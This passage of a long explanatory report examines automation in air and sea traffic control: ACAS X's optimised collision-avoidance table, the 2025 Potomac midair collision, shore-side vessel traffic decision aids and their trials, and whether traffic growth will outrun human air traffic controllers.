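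Some pilots also failed to respond, responded late or went the wrong way. The FAA says better logic and training have greatly reduced these problems, and that most crews who still don't respond can see the other aircraft or are approaching parallel runways. Unnecessary alerts make pilots less likely to keep complying, and one aim of the successor to TCAS was to reduce these alerts without losing protection.

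### ACAS X: a table in place of rules

Programmers wrote the TCAS logic by hand over many years. According to *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, a 2010 report for the FAA, nobody could recover the justification for some of the rules by then. Changing one rule could affect encounters that another rule had been written to handle.

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe the replacement, ACAS X. Instead of writing rules for when to alert, engineers specify what can happen and how bad each outcome is, and a computer calculates the best advisory for every situation in advance. The method has four ingredients:

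- A state describes the encounter at one moment, including the aircraft's relative position and their speeds. The full problem may need as many as 10 million states.
- The actions are the possible advisories, such as climb, descend or no alert.
- Costs express what the system should avoid. A near collision has a very large cost and an advisory a small one. Reversing or strengthening an advisory also costs something.
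- Uncertainty enters as probabilities. After a climb advisory the pilot may respond at once, late or weakly, and the other aircraft may change course. The sensors also leave some doubt about the present state.

The calculation, called dynamic programming, starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. At that moment the cost of every state is known: high if the aircraft are in the same place, and zero if they are not. One step earlier, the computer works out the expected cost of each action and keeps the lowest:

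J(s, t) = min over a of [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′, t + 1)]

Here J(s, t) is the lowest expected cost from state s at time t, and c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states. Repeating the step fills in the table back to the start of the encounter.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory carries a penalty of 10. In one state, the risk of a near collision is 0.4% if the system stays silent and 0.1% if it orders a climb. The expected penalty is 40 for silence and 20 for the climb (10 for the advisory plus 10 for the remaining risk), so the table will contain "climb". If the risk with silence were only 0.05%, its expected penalty would be 5, and waiting would be better than any advisory, since each carries a penalty of at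 least 10.

An encounter has more possible paths than the universe has particles, but this method accounts for all of them in about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. The resulting table takes up about 300 megabytes. Once a second, the equipment estimates which states the aircraft may be in and looks up the best action. It doesn't learn or change the table in flight, so regulators can examine the table every aircraft will use.

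Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and there is still time, the table may delay the alert, which TCAS did not do. The delay is useful because one aircraft will probably drift above the other, and an early advisory might choose the wrong direction and need reversing.

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS in simulation. ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% and the overall alert rate by 40%. It issued 56% fewer alerts when aircraft were deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically, and 78% fewer at 1,000 feet. The 500-foot encounters alone had produced about half of the TCAS advisories recorded in the United States, although the aircraft were flying normally and safely.

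The paper also gives the safety improvement as 54%, but its own figures support a reduction of about 46%. Compared with having no system, the risk of a near collision was 8.96% with TCAS and 4.80% with ACAS X, so 54% is the share of the TCAS risk that remained.

On approaches to parallel runways, ACAS X issued 38% more alerts than TCAS, because the engineers had not included such approaches in the model. The optimisation can find the best action only for the encounters and penalties that people specify. Expert judgement therefore still matters, and the team adjusted the system over six rounds of tests, using recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters as well as artificial ones. *ACAS X*, by the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, reports billions of virtual flight hours of later testing.

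### The Washington collision

Both the old and the new system can help only when they can issue an order. TCAS II suppresses all resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, because an order to descend there could be fatal and aircraft near an airport often pass close to one another in normal operations.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet from Wichita, was about to land at Reagan National when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), from the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, attributes the collision partly to failures of airspace design, oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army.

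Helicopter routes ran close to the airport's approach paths. To keep traffic moving and reduce their own workload, controllers often let helicopter crews separate themselves from airliners by sight. The controller expected the Black Hawk's crew to have flight 5342 in view, and the crew believed it could see the traffic, but investigators concluded that the controller was wrong. The helicopter was also above the published altitude for its route. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* recounts that a blocked radio transmission kept the crew from hearing part of an instruction to pass behind the jet.

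A conflict alert was active in the tower when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart on converging courses, according to an NTSB board presentation (2026). The controller should then have issued a safety alert with updated traffic information and, if feasible, another course to fly, but neither crew received one. Investigators said this alert would have made both crews more aware of the danger and might have allowed them to avoid the collision.

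The jet's TCAS worked as designed, but the altitude limit prevented it from issuing a resolution advisory. FAA guidance, which the airline had adopted, prohibited the pilots from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone. They could only look for the helicopter, with little information to help them. The NTSB found that the controller never told them about it, and they could not hear its crew because the two aircraft were using different radio frequencies. The helicopter had no integrated system to warn of traffic.

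At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had to choose between two contrary orders. At Washington, the jet's crew received no order from either the controller or the computer to avoid the helicopter. Simply removing the altitude limit would create new dangers, because pilots would have to respond to sudden advisories, many of them unnecessary, while landing.

Investigators also simulated the helicopter with ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X for rotorcraft that is still in development. In the simulation, ACAS Xr cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 50% without any change to the altitude limits on the airliner's TCAS, according to NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026). If its crew had followed the advisory, the helicopter could have moved away while the jet continued its approach.

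## Which parts of sea traffic management are already automated?

Computers on the bridge and ashore track ships, predict how close they will pass and raise alarms, and an autopilot can hold a ship to its planned route. Most of the software only provides information, which is the lowest step on the automation scale. A person still decides on nearly every turn or change of speed that keeps two ships apart, and no equipment on a crewed ship has the authority that TCAS has over an airliner's crew.

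### Radar and AIS

A ship's radar measures the distance and bearing of anything that reflects its pulses. The other vessel doesn't have to transmit, but radar cannot identify it. Officers used to mark each echo by hand every few minutes and draw a line through the marks to see where the vessel was heading. An automatic plotting aid now follows the echoes from sweep to sweep and calculates each vessel's course and speed. It needs about three minutes of steady tracking to do this well, so its figures lag when a vessel turns.

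The Automatic Identification System (AIS) is a radio that broadcasts a ship's name, position, course and speed every few seconds while it is under way. It can reveal a ship behind a headland that blocks radar. AIS shows only what each ship sends, and some signals are false. The position comes from the ship's own satellite receiver, and the crew types in the destination and draught. Passenger ships of any size and other ships of at least 300 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) must carry AIS on international voyages. For domestic voyages in Japan, the threshold is 500 gross tonnage, according to Japan's Cabinet Office in *海上交通* ("Maritime Traffic").

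### How close will two ships pass?

Suppose a ship is steering north at 12 knots in clear weather. Another ship, 6 miles east and 6 miles north of it, is steering west at 15 knots. The bridge computer treats the first ship as if it were standing still. It takes r, the other ship's position relative to the first, and v, the other ship's velocity minus the first ship's. With east and north as the positive directions:

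r = (6, 6) miles

v = (−15, 0) − (0, 12) = (−15, −12) knots

If neither ship turns or changes speed, they are closest at time t, when the distance between them is d:

t = −(r·v)/|v|²

d = |r + vt|

Here r·v is 6 × (−15) + 6 × (−12) = −162 and |v|² is 15² + 12² = 369, so t is 162/369 of an hour, or about 26 minutes. By then the other ship will be 0.59 miles west and 0.73 miles north of the first, which makes d 0.94 miles. The other ship will have crossed the first ship's bow about two minutes earlier.

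If the other ship were doing 12 knots, v would be (−12, −12), which points straight back along r. Then d would be zero, and the ships would collide after 30 minutes. An officer could notice the collision course without a computer, because the other ship would stay on the same compass bearing as it came closer.

The northbound ship gives way. When two power-driven vessels are crossing and risk colliding, the COLREGs require the one with the other on its starboard (right) side to keep clear and, if possible, avoid passing ahead. The other ship holds its course and speed, but may act if the first does not, and must act once the first ship can no longer prevent the collision alone. If the northbound ship immediately turned 30 degrees to starboard, it would pass behind the other at a distance of 2.7 miles where they would otherwise have passed 0.94 miles apart, or 2.2 miles where they would otherwise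 have collided. Many plotting aids let the officer test such a turn on the screen first.

The officer still has to judge whether 0.94 miles is safe. The formula also leaves out visibility, which changes the rules. When ships cannot see each other in fog, neither is entitled to hold its course and leave the other to keep clear.

### What the software at a shore centre does

A VTS centre makes the same calculation for every pair of ships in its area, but first it has to establish where the ships are. IALA's *Producing Requirements for the Core VTS system* (2024), a draft guideline from the international body for aids to navigation, explains how the software combines data from its sensors. The software compares each new radar detection with the ships it is already tracking. If a detection matches none of them, the software starts a tentative track, which it confirms if later detections fit and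 otherwise discards. AIS reports add the ships' names and improve the estimates of their positions. A more sensitive setting finds more small boats but also produces more false tracks, for example from birds.

An experienced operator can misidentify a radar track that has no AIS data. *Evaluation of a Digital Assistant Concept for Vessel Traffic Service Operators* (Praetorius, Lundberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from one evening in July 2009, when an operator near Gothenburg noticed a track moving oddly and took it for a fishing vessel because it had no AIS data. About half an hour later, the chemical tanker Maria M reported that it had run aground. Investigators concluded that the operator should have reacted, even though the tanker was outside the VTS area.

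Software can flag odd movements of this kind. The simplest method is to set limits on speed, rate of turn or distance from the usual route. *LEAS* (Stach and Koch, 2025) describes a more elaborate method, which a German research project built into a demonstrator for VTS centres. The program divides the sea into hexagonal cells and uses past AIS data to learn which courses and speeds are normal in each. It flags a ship that leaves a traffic lane and heads for an offshore wind farm. If the ship is a maintenance vessel, a further rule removes the flag for an unusual course and lowers the wind farm alert from a warning to a caution, the lowest of four levels. Because engineers wrote these rules explicitly, an operator can trace why an alert appeared.

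IALA recommends alerting the operator to a close encounter only when both the distance at closest approach and the time until then fall below set limits. With limits of 1 mile and 20 minutes, the two ships in the example would set off an alert after about six minutes. A distance limit alone would also set off alerts for encounters hours away. Some systems instead draw a zone around each ship and warn when another ship is likely to enter it. Others compare a ship's draught with the depth and tide ahead, or check whether an anchored ship is drifting.

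Congestion forecasts predict where many ships will converge. Singapore's port authority, the MPA, began work on such forecasts in 2018 with Fujitsu and two research institutions. According to A*STAR, the country's science agency, the partners hoped to identify a congested area perhaps 30 minutes before it formed and a near miss 10 minutes ahead.

### Scheduling arrivals

Ships often hurry to a port and then wait at anchor because the berth is still occupied. Arrival software is meant to prevent this by combining ships' estimated arrival times with the availability of berths, marine pilots and tugs. The port can then give each ship a time slot and ask it to slow down, a practice called just-in-time arrival.

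Suppose a ship is 240 miles away and doing 16 knots. It will arrive in 15 hours, but its berth will not be free for 20. At 12 knots it would arrive on time. Fuel use per mile rises roughly with the square of speed, so the ship would burn about 44% less fuel over that distance.

The slot resembles the departure slots that computers assign to airliners, but it is less binding. The port can keep the ship waiting outside but can't order it to slow down on the high seas, and the ship's charter contract may require it to sail at normal speed. The forecast depends on many companies sharing their plans, so Rotterdam's port authority developed Pronto, a platform where shipping lines, terminals and service companies share the expected time of each step in a port call.

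Suppliers and ship agents in Singapore's port have had to coordinate deliveries to ships by hand, which often causes delays. In March 2026 the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore (MPA) announced a nine-month test in which selected companies would plan deliveries on a "digital twin", a live computer model of the port, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore to develop maritime master plan to guide sector's development*. The MPA expects ships to spend less time idle.

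### Do the decision aids help?

Operators like some of the new tools, but the trials give only limited evidence that the tools make traffic safer.

The German demonstrator had its final trial in March and April 2025 at the VTS centres in Warnemünde and Travemünde (Befort, Motz and colleagues, 2025, *LEAS Landseitige Entscheidungsempfehlungen für Verkehrslagen mit hochautomatisierten bzw. autonomen Schiffen*). Twelve serving operators worked through three simulated traffic scenarios of about 20 minutes each, while a researcher played the ships' side of the radio traffic. The team paused the simulation to ask questions and interviewed the operators afterwards.

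Ten operators completed a usability questionnaire on the demonstrator, and the average scores were all positive, between 4 and 6. They found the display easy to learn and the hazards quick to spot. They had complained that the alerts in their existing systems were too generic, badly sorted and often trivial. The demonstrator lacked some ordinary functions they wanted, including a tool for measuring the closest approach between two ships.

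These scores show that operators found the demonstrator usable, but not that it helped them catch more dangers. Befort and colleagues expect the demonstrator to shorten the time needed to detect a hazard, but the trial did not measure this, and they note that ten people are too few for statistical tests. Stach and Koch report that the software detected every hazardous situation in the scenarios. This is a weak test because the developers had used set scenarios to check the software throughout the project. Counting the dangers the software missed and the false alerts it raised in a month of ordinary traffic would be more useful.

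The Swedish trial by Praetorius and colleagues was smaller and tested an idea more than a product. Four VTS operators worked in a simulator with a digital assistant that displayed short messages, for example that a ship had left its route. A researcher triggered the messages from another computer, so the trial could not show whether real software would send them at the right moment. The operators found the messages relevant and thought the assistant could help under pressure, but they didn't always agree with its suggestions. One operator was dealing with a ship dragging its anchor when a message appeared about another area that the operator had not looked at for 20 minutes.

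Fujitsu's trial in Tokyo Bay compared controllers' work with and without its collision-prediction software. From December 2019 to March 2020, six experienced controllers and instructors handled simulations of past near misses at the bay's VTS training facility. Fujitsu (2020) analysed 36 patterns, which varied by area and controller experience. When controllers could see the software's predictions, they warned ships about two minutes earlier on average and issued nearly twice as many warnings.

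The two minutes are valuable if the warnings were justified, because the ships in the example above get more than half a mile closer in that time. But it is hard to tell whether twice as many warnings is an improvement. Fujitsu calls them preventive, yet some may have gone to ships that would have passed safely anyway, and crews who hear too many warnings may stop paying attention.

The software itself evidently produced false alerts. The early version worked from each ship's current position, speed and direction, which can mislead in a bay where ships follow bends in the channel. Fujitsu added another algorithm for such routes and tested it with the Japan Coast Guard until September 2021. The company reports that it cut unnecessary alerts by about 90% (Fujitsu, 2021).

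In Singapore, about ten MPA officers helped Fujitsu test its predictions on past traffic over 24 months. Fujitsu (2019) reported that the software could flag a risk about 10 minutes before a near miss, which in theory would leave an operator some 5 minutes to advise the ships. This matched the hopes expressed in 2018, but the software detected congested areas only up to 15 minutes ahead, half the 30 minutes the partners had mentioned. The test used recordings, so nobody had to act on the warnings, and Fujitsu did not report how many were false.

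### What has entered service

Singapore and Japan are moving these tools into daily use, though slowly. In August 2026 the MPA put into service a command system that gives its officers a real-time view of port activities and risks, as Xinhua reports in *Singapore launches maritime safety initiatives* (2026). The system was meant to combine 29 existing data sources, according to PortNews' *Singapore launches near-miss and port command systems, teams with Ocean Infinity*. The officers still coordinate the response themselves.

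Collision prediction is part of a separate project to replace Singapore's current VTS software. Three suppliers won contracts in 2024 to build prototypes over 15 months, according to Shipping Australia's *Singapore to deploy A.I. to boost navigational safety* (2024). The design, installation and testing phase runs until 2027, and even the finished system is meant to give captains better information so they can act early, as Kuehne+Nagel's *Singapore to develop AI-enabled vessel traffic management system* explains.

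The Japan Coast Guard combines radar and AIS to watch its busiest routes. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, a 2023 policy calls for the coast guard's VTS centres to start using functions that support controllers.

### Why the shore only advises

A VTS instruction normally states the result the operator wants, such as keeping out of a channel, and leaves the course and engine orders to the master. The most obvious reason is the master's legal authority, but there is also a practical one. The bridge team knows how quickly the ship turns with its present load and whether the engine is working properly, while the VTS operator usually sees only the ship's track.

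The German project originally meant its software to propose specific manoeuvres. VTS operators don't want it to go that far for now, so after discussions with them and other experts, the developers chose to have it gather the information an operator needs to decide.

Shore software also has an incomplete picture of the traffic. Many small craft carry no AIS, and radar can lose them among waves or merge them with a larger ship nearby. A program that orders a ship to turn away from one vessel might therefore send it towards a boat it hasn't detected. Pleasure boats, fishing boats and angling boats made up about 70% of the vessels in accidents around Japan, according to Japan's Cabinet Office, though that figure covers accidents of all kinds, not just collisions with large ships.

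Voice radio is the remaining gap. Ships meeting head-on normally each turn right, but two ships may agree by radio to pass "green to green", or starboard side to starboard side. A program that uses only their tracks could wrongly classify this as a dangerous error. Stach and Koch's demonstrator transcribes speech and recognises a few simple cases, including such agreements and mayday calls, but the trials used a microphone instead of a radio.

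Operators also learn from how a crew answers. All four operators in the Swedish trial preferred voice for urgent warnings, and one asked about text messages, "How do you know that someone has understood?" Someone on the bridge can press a button to acknowledge a message without understanding it. If the crew member sounds hesitant on the radio, the operator at least knows to try again.

### What VDES would change

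The VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) is the planned alternative to AIS. It keeps the functions of AIS and adds faster data links between ships and with the shore. The extra capacity would help in crowded waters, where IALA warns that the two AIS channels could become overloaded. VDES can also authenticate messages, which makes false position signals harder to pass off as genuine. In May 2026 IMO adopted rules that will let ships carry VDES in place of AIS, and it expects them to take effect on 1 January 2028.

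For traffic management, the biggest gain may come from ships exchanging planned routes, a use that Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) highlights in its summary of the IMO negotiations, *国際海事機関（IMO）第12回航行安全・無線通信・捜索救助小委員会（NCSR 12）開催結果概要* (2025). Suppose the westbound ship in the example plans to turn north after 10 minutes. The two ships would then never come within 5 miles of each other, but until the turn, a straight-line calculation would keep predicting a pass at 0.94 miles. Software that had the planned route could predict the correct distance from the start, much as conflict detection in aviation uses the flight plan.

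A shared route would still only show the master's intention, since the master could leave it at any time without asking for a new clearance. Because ships may choose between the two systems, many could keep AIS for years, and software would have to estimate their next turn. The change by itself also would not put transmitters on the small craft that carry none today.

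## Does growing traffic outrun human controllers?

Most of the software described so far leaves the decision to a person. The usual argument for going further is that traffic will outgrow what people can handle. Baspinar and Koyuncu (2021), in *Optimization-Based Autonomous Air Traffic Control for Airspace Capacity Improvement*, write that high-level automation support "seems inevitable" if the system is to meet rising demand. The full argument needs four premises:

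1. A controller's work grows faster than the number of aircraft.
2. Dividing the airspace among more controllers helps less and less.
3. Traffic will grow enough for this to matter.
4. Nothing short of automation will relieve the pressure.

Controllers' work grows faster than traffic, though by much less than is popularly calculated, and adding controllers brings diminishing returns. But traffic forecasts for 2050 range from slight growth to a rise of more than 60%, today's shortages are due more to hiring and training than to growth, and other remedies remain. The argument that traffic will outrun human controllers hardly applies to navigation at sea, because every additional ship brings its own officers.

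### Counting pairs

A controller has to keep every aircraft clear of every other one. With n aircraft, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to keep apart, so increasing traffic by half, from 20 aircraft to 30, more than doubles the number of pairs, from 190 to 435.

However, most pairs need no attention because routes and flight levels keep them apart. Suppose 20 aircraft are spread evenly over five levels. Each level holds four aircraft, or six pairs, so only 30 pairs could meet without climbing or descending. With 30 aircraft, there would be 75. That is more than double, but both totals are far below the number of all possible pairs. One-way routes also help, since aircraft that follow one another at the same speed never get closer. Flights that climb or descend lose some of this separation because they cross other levels.

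Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, estimated how often pairs come into conflict. Each aircraft has a zone around it that others should not enter. The more airspace this zone sweeps through in an hour, relative to the size of the sector, the more likely a conflict is. Over all pairs, this gives

C = 2 × H × V × S × N² / Q

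Here C is the number of conflicts per hour, H and V are the horizontal and vertical distances within which two aircraft count as too close, and S is the average closing speed. N is the number of aircraft and Q is the volume of the sector. If every aircraft flew in the same direction at the same speed, S would be zero and there would be no conflicts, however heavy the traffic.

Their sample sector has a volume of 10,000 cubic nautical miles, and aircraft take 20 minutes to cross it. With distances of 7 miles and 1,000 feet and a closing speed of 440 knots, 16 aircraft produce about 26 conflicts an hour, or 28 after a correction for random swings in the count. The model allows 50 seconds of work for each conflict, 15 seconds for each aircraft passing through, and 2 seconds of routine checking per aircraft every five minutes. Background tasks take another 10% of the team's time. The formula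 then gives these workloads:

| Share of the team's time | 8 aircraft | 16 aircraft | 24 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background tasks | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Accepting aircraft and handing them on | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Routine checking | 5% | 11% | 16% |
| Conflicts | 10% | 38% | 84% |
| Total | 35% | 79% | 140% |

In earlier simulations, controllers reported being fully loaded when about 80% of their time was occupied, so this sector is full at 16 aircraft. Going from 16 to 24 aircraft would increase the number of aircraft pairs by 130% but the controller's workload by only 78%.

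The increase may be smaller still. In *En Route Sector Capacity Model*, Welch (2015) fitted a later version of the model to 8,922 daily traffic peaks from American sectors in 2007. In this version, when an average sector is full, routine work such as monitoring and spacing flights takes about five times as long as either conflicts or handovers. Routine work grows in proportion to traffic, so 50% more traffic would mean about 61% more total work. Conflicts take up the most time only in very small sectors operating near their limit.

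Neither study timed controllers. Both inferred the division of tasks from peak aircraft counts in sectors, and very different divisions fit those counts almost equally well. The 2015 model missed the observed peaks by 5.9 aircraft on average, compared with 6.8 for a model in which handovers were the only variable work. Both errors are large mainly because most sectors never fill up. Still, routine work was the largest part in all 38 of the next-best solutions, whose errors were within 1% of the best. Welch concluded that routine tasks were the best candidates for decision support, which is a much smaller step than letting software separate aircraft on its own.

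### Why splitting sectors helps less each time

If the centre splits the full sample sector in half across the direction of flow, each of two teams has 8 of the 16 aircraft at a time. Each team's conflict work and routine checking roughly halve, but its handover work stays the same because every aircraft still passes through both halves. Background tasks don't shrink either.

Under the 2007 formula, the split reduces each team's workload from 79% to about 56%. A second split, into quarters, reduces it only to about 44%. Handovers and background tasks would keep each team busy 30% of the time, however small the sectors became.

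Welch and colleagues also found that a sector's capacity grows roughly with the square root of its volume. Splitting a sector in half therefore lets the same airspace hold about 41% more aircraft, but requires twice as many controllers. To handle 50% more traffic in airspace that was already full, a centre would need about 2.25 times as many controller teams. *Determinants of Performance in European ATM* (Standfuss, Fricke and colleagues, 2023) reports the same diminishing gains in Europe.

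Small sectors also leave less time to plan. At 480 knots, an aircraft crosses 40 miles in five minutes, but conflict detection software can look about 20 minutes ahead, so many of the conflicts it predicts would occur in another controller's sector. *Propagators and Violation Functions for Geometric and Workload Constraints* (2014), on drawing sector boundaries by computer, suggests requiring every flight to stay in a sector for a minimum time, such as two minutes, because shorter stays do not justify the coordination and leave the controller unable to manage conflicts. DLR (2011), the German aerospace centre, adds that each sector needs its own radio frequency and that the supply of frequencies will eventually run out.

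How soon splitting stops being worthwhile depends heavily on how long a handover takes. The 2007 model uses 15 seconds per aircraft, but Welch's later fit gives 3.2 seconds and puts handovers below 10% of the work in most full sectors. If the later fit is right, splitting remains useful for longer than the calculation above suggests. The 2015 model also predicts that conflicts limit the smallest sectors, while the people who design and run sectors usually think handovers do.

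Human controllers limit how much traffic the airspace can hold. Separation standards alone would allow roughly one aircraft in every 30 cubic nautical miles. The high-altitude airspace that Welch and colleagues studied had one in about every 2,700 at its busiest moment. No system could pack aircraft as tightly as the standards allow, because aircraft need room to turn and eventually have to land. Still, the 90-fold gap is the best reason to think that software could fit more traffic into the same airspace. In *Estimating capacity of Europe's airspace using a simulation model*, Majumdar and Polak (2001) predicted that controllers' workload would remain the limiting factor despite new technology and procedures.

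### How much traffic to expect

European air traffic has only just recovered from the pandemic. The network handled 11,122,837 flights in 2025, 4.1% more than in 2024, according to EUROCONTROL (2026). That was only about 16,800 more than in 2019, according to ATC Network's *2025 European aviation in numbers*, meaning almost no net growth in six years.

EUROCONTROL's long-term outlook, reported by ATC Network, presents three cases for 2050. The table compares them with 2025, although the outlook covers a slightly different group of countries. The work column uses the proportions from the 2015 workload model.

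| Case | Flights in 2050 | Change in traffic | Change in work | Change in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12.2 million | +10% | +11% | +20% |
| Base | 15.4 million | +38% | +46% | +92% |
| High | 18.0 million | +62% | +76% | +162% |

The last column also shows how many more teams Europe would need if it relied on splitting sectors and the square-root rule held. In the low case, the number of teams would grow by about a fifth over 25 years, which looks like an ordinary hiring problem. It would nearly double in the base case and grow to 2.6 times its current level in the high case, which would be very hard to staff.

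These calculations are pessimistic because they assume that every sector is already full and that traffic grows at the same rate everywhere. Most of the American sectors in the 2015 study peaked well below capacity because demand was too low to fill them. Growth in Europe is uneven. EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Overview 2025* (2026) shows 20% more flights than in 2019 in Türkiye's airspace and 7% fewer in Germany's.

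### What causes the delays in Europe?

Flow restrictions in en route airspace delayed the average European flight by 1.7 minutes in 2025, nearly twice the 0.9-minute target. EUROCONTROL attributes 58% of this delay to capacity and staffing and 28% to weather. An official report on the summer, quoted by Euronews (2025), attributed delays to a structural lack of capacity "largely driven by a lack of ATCOs" (air traffic controllers).

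The official delay categories don't separate growth from understaffing very well. EUROCONTROL (2025) attributed 1.7 minutes of delay per flight to capacity problems and 0.5 minutes to staffing problems in July 2025. But a centre that lacks the controllers to open another sector may record the resulting delay as a capacity problem.

Differences between countries suggest that delays depend more on local staffing and management than on a general limit on what human controllers can handle. In a single year, capacity and staffing delays fell by 87% in Hungary and 78% in Croatia but rose by 67% in France, while traffic across Europe rose by 4%. Germany produced 14% of Europe's en route delay with less traffic than in 2019, so growth since then cannot be the reason. However, there is also evidence that growth contributes to delays. Traffic rose by 8% at the Skopje centre and 11% at Sarajevo, and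 most of the delay at both came from capacity problems.

Controller workload also contributes to weather delays. Cho, Welch and Underhill (2011) explain in *Analytical Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity in Convective Weather* that storms close off airspace and push aircraft together, which creates more conflicts, and that controllers must reroute flights around the storms. Software that reduced this work could prevent some delays, but it could not reopen the airspace inside a storm.

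Automation could not add a runway. If an airport can land 40 aircraft an hour, better separation en route only gets the forty-first to the queue sooner. EUROCONTROL expects some major airports to operate at or near their maximum capacity by 2050. Airport restrictions already add 0.7 minutes of delay per flight, mostly because of weather or limited airport capacity.

Together, these restrictions accounted for 2.4 minutes of the average 14.6-minute departure delay per flight. Most of the rest came from late incoming aircraft and airlines' own problems, such as slow turnarounds. Air traffic control had delayed some of those incoming aircraft, so its true share of the delay is higher than one-sixth, but even perfect automation of control would leave many flights late.

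### The American staffing dispute

American air traffic has not clearly outgrown its controllers. According to the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, traffic is 16% below its 2000 peak and the total number of controllers and trainees is only 3% below. But over the past decade, traffic has risen slightly while the number of fully certified controllers has fallen slightly.

Too little hiring explains much of that fall. Between 2013 and 2023 the FAA lost an average of 1,330 controllers and trainees a year and hired 1,210, according to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025). Budget cuts, a government shutdown and the pandemic all interrupted recruitment or training. By 2023 the FAA had about 950 fewer certified controllers. Staff are also badly distributed, with about 60% of facilities more than 10% above or below their staffing targets.

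In April 2026 the FAA had about 11,000 certified controllers. The next month it lowered its target from 14,633 to 12,563. Most of the cut came from a change in the "availability factor", a multiplier that allows for the time controllers spend on leave, in training or on other duties. After a National Academies review that Congress had ordered, the FAA reduced this factor from 2.14 to 1.87, which alone would lower the target to about 12,800.

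The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA) prefers a staffing model it developed with the FAA. That model calculates how many controllers a facility needs on a typical busy day, based partly on input from local managers (Tuquero, 2026, *Did Trump's FAA slash the staffing target for air traffic control?*). The National Academies committee preferred the FAA's own model because the joint model could not forecast staffing from projected traffic.

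NATCA had already rejected the review in *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (2025). The union said the country was about 3,800 controllers short and 41% of certified controllers worked ten-hour days, six days a week. Niles's *Union Says Peak Controller Hiring Will Continue* reports that when the new plan came out, the union called it a "failed approach" and blamed a similar plan 12 years earlier for the present shortage.

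The union is right that the shortage is serious, but the staffing record doesn't show that the FAA's model caused it. Most facilities were not staffed to the model's targets, so their problems don't show whether those targets were too low. The FAA's hiring plans also don't depend much on which model it uses. Michael McCormick, a professor who helped develop the joint model, told Tuquero that the agency needs more than 2,000 recruits a year for at least three years under either model.

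The FAA also thinks it can get more work from the controllers it has. They spent an average of 4.01 hours of each eight-hour shift directing traffic in 2025, down from 4.68 in 2008. Yet overtime rose from 2.4% to 7.3% over the same period and cost $259 million in 2025. Managers still write schedules by hand. The FAA says modern scheduling software could raise the average to more than five hours and provide the equivalent of a fully staffed workforce.

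If 11,000 controllers averaged about 4.6 hours each, they could match the work of 12,563 at today's average, and controllers averaged more than that in 2008. But a controller certified in Denver cannot fill a gap in New York without retraining, and spare time at 5 a.m. does not help with traffic at 5 p.m. Controllers also need rest from concentrated work. Better schedules, which the union would have to negotiate, could probably close part of the staffing gap.

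Training, which the FAA calls the main constraint on growth, is slower to fix. Certification usually takes two to three years. The agency plans to hire 6,900 people from 2026 to 2028 but expects to lose 5,307 controllers and trainees, many of whom will fail or leave during training. It forecasts that the number of fully certified controllers will rise by only about 600, to 11,312. This small increase strengthens the case for time-saving tools, even where traffic is not growing.

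### What could be done instead

The most direct alternative is to limit the number of flights. The FAA already does this when it is short of controllers, and many crowded airports ration take-offs and landings months ahead. Limits protect safety without new technology, but passengers face higher fares or fewer flights. A milder version spreads the same flights over the day. According to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026), FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford estimated in May 2026 that smoothing schedules in advance, which SMART is meant to support, could save about $1 billion a month in crew, fuel and maintenance costs. He gave this rough figure at an airline conference, and it assumes airlines would give up popular departure times.

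Centres can also use their staff more flexibly. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *More efficient airspace management* describes a tool that recommends when to join or split sectors as demand changes, so that controllers work where the traffic is. This flexibility is limited because controllers are licensed only for certain groups of sectors. The potential gain is large because centres differ so much in efficiency. The SESAR Joint Undertaking (2019) proposed redesigning airspace and sharing data to raise every centre to the level of the best 10–20% at the time. However, Standfuss and colleagues found that efficiency depends significantly on traffic patterns and airlines' decisions, so some of the difference may be beyond a centre's control.

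Airspace designers could put more traffic on orderly routes. Welch calculated that a long, tube-shaped sector with all aircraft cruising at constant altitudes could hold about 28 aircraft under manual control, compared with the FAA's usual limit of 18. Such sectors would suit busy routes between large cities but not airspace where flights climb, descend and cross.

A more radical idea is to give each controller a set of flights instead of a block of airspace, or sector. CORDIS's *Flight Centric ATC Project*, on a European research programme, argues that control by sectors is reaching its limits. If one controller stayed with a flight across a large area, most handovers would disappear and a centre could add staff without making sectors smaller. But two aircraft in conflict might then have different controllers, who would need a rule for which of them acts. Software would probably have to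 find these conflicts and assign each one to a controller, so this approach would need more automation, though not full automation.

Remote towers help at quiet airports. Cameras send a view of the runway to a centre that may be far away, where controllers watch it on screens and direct the traffic. Sweden opened the first such service in 2015. Remote towers save staff mainly when one controller can look after several airports, and they don't ease the load on crowded en route sectors.

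Airlines can also carry more people on each flight. European passenger numbers recovered from the pandemic a year before flight numbers did. EUROCONTROL's base case has 38% more flights in 2050 than in 2025. If aircraft carried 15% more passengers on average by 2050, the same demand would require only about 20% more flights, but passengers would have fewer departures to choose from, especially on routes with few passengers.

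None of these measures would absorb the high forecast alone. Together they could plausibly cover the low one and much of the base case.

### Why the argument is different at sea

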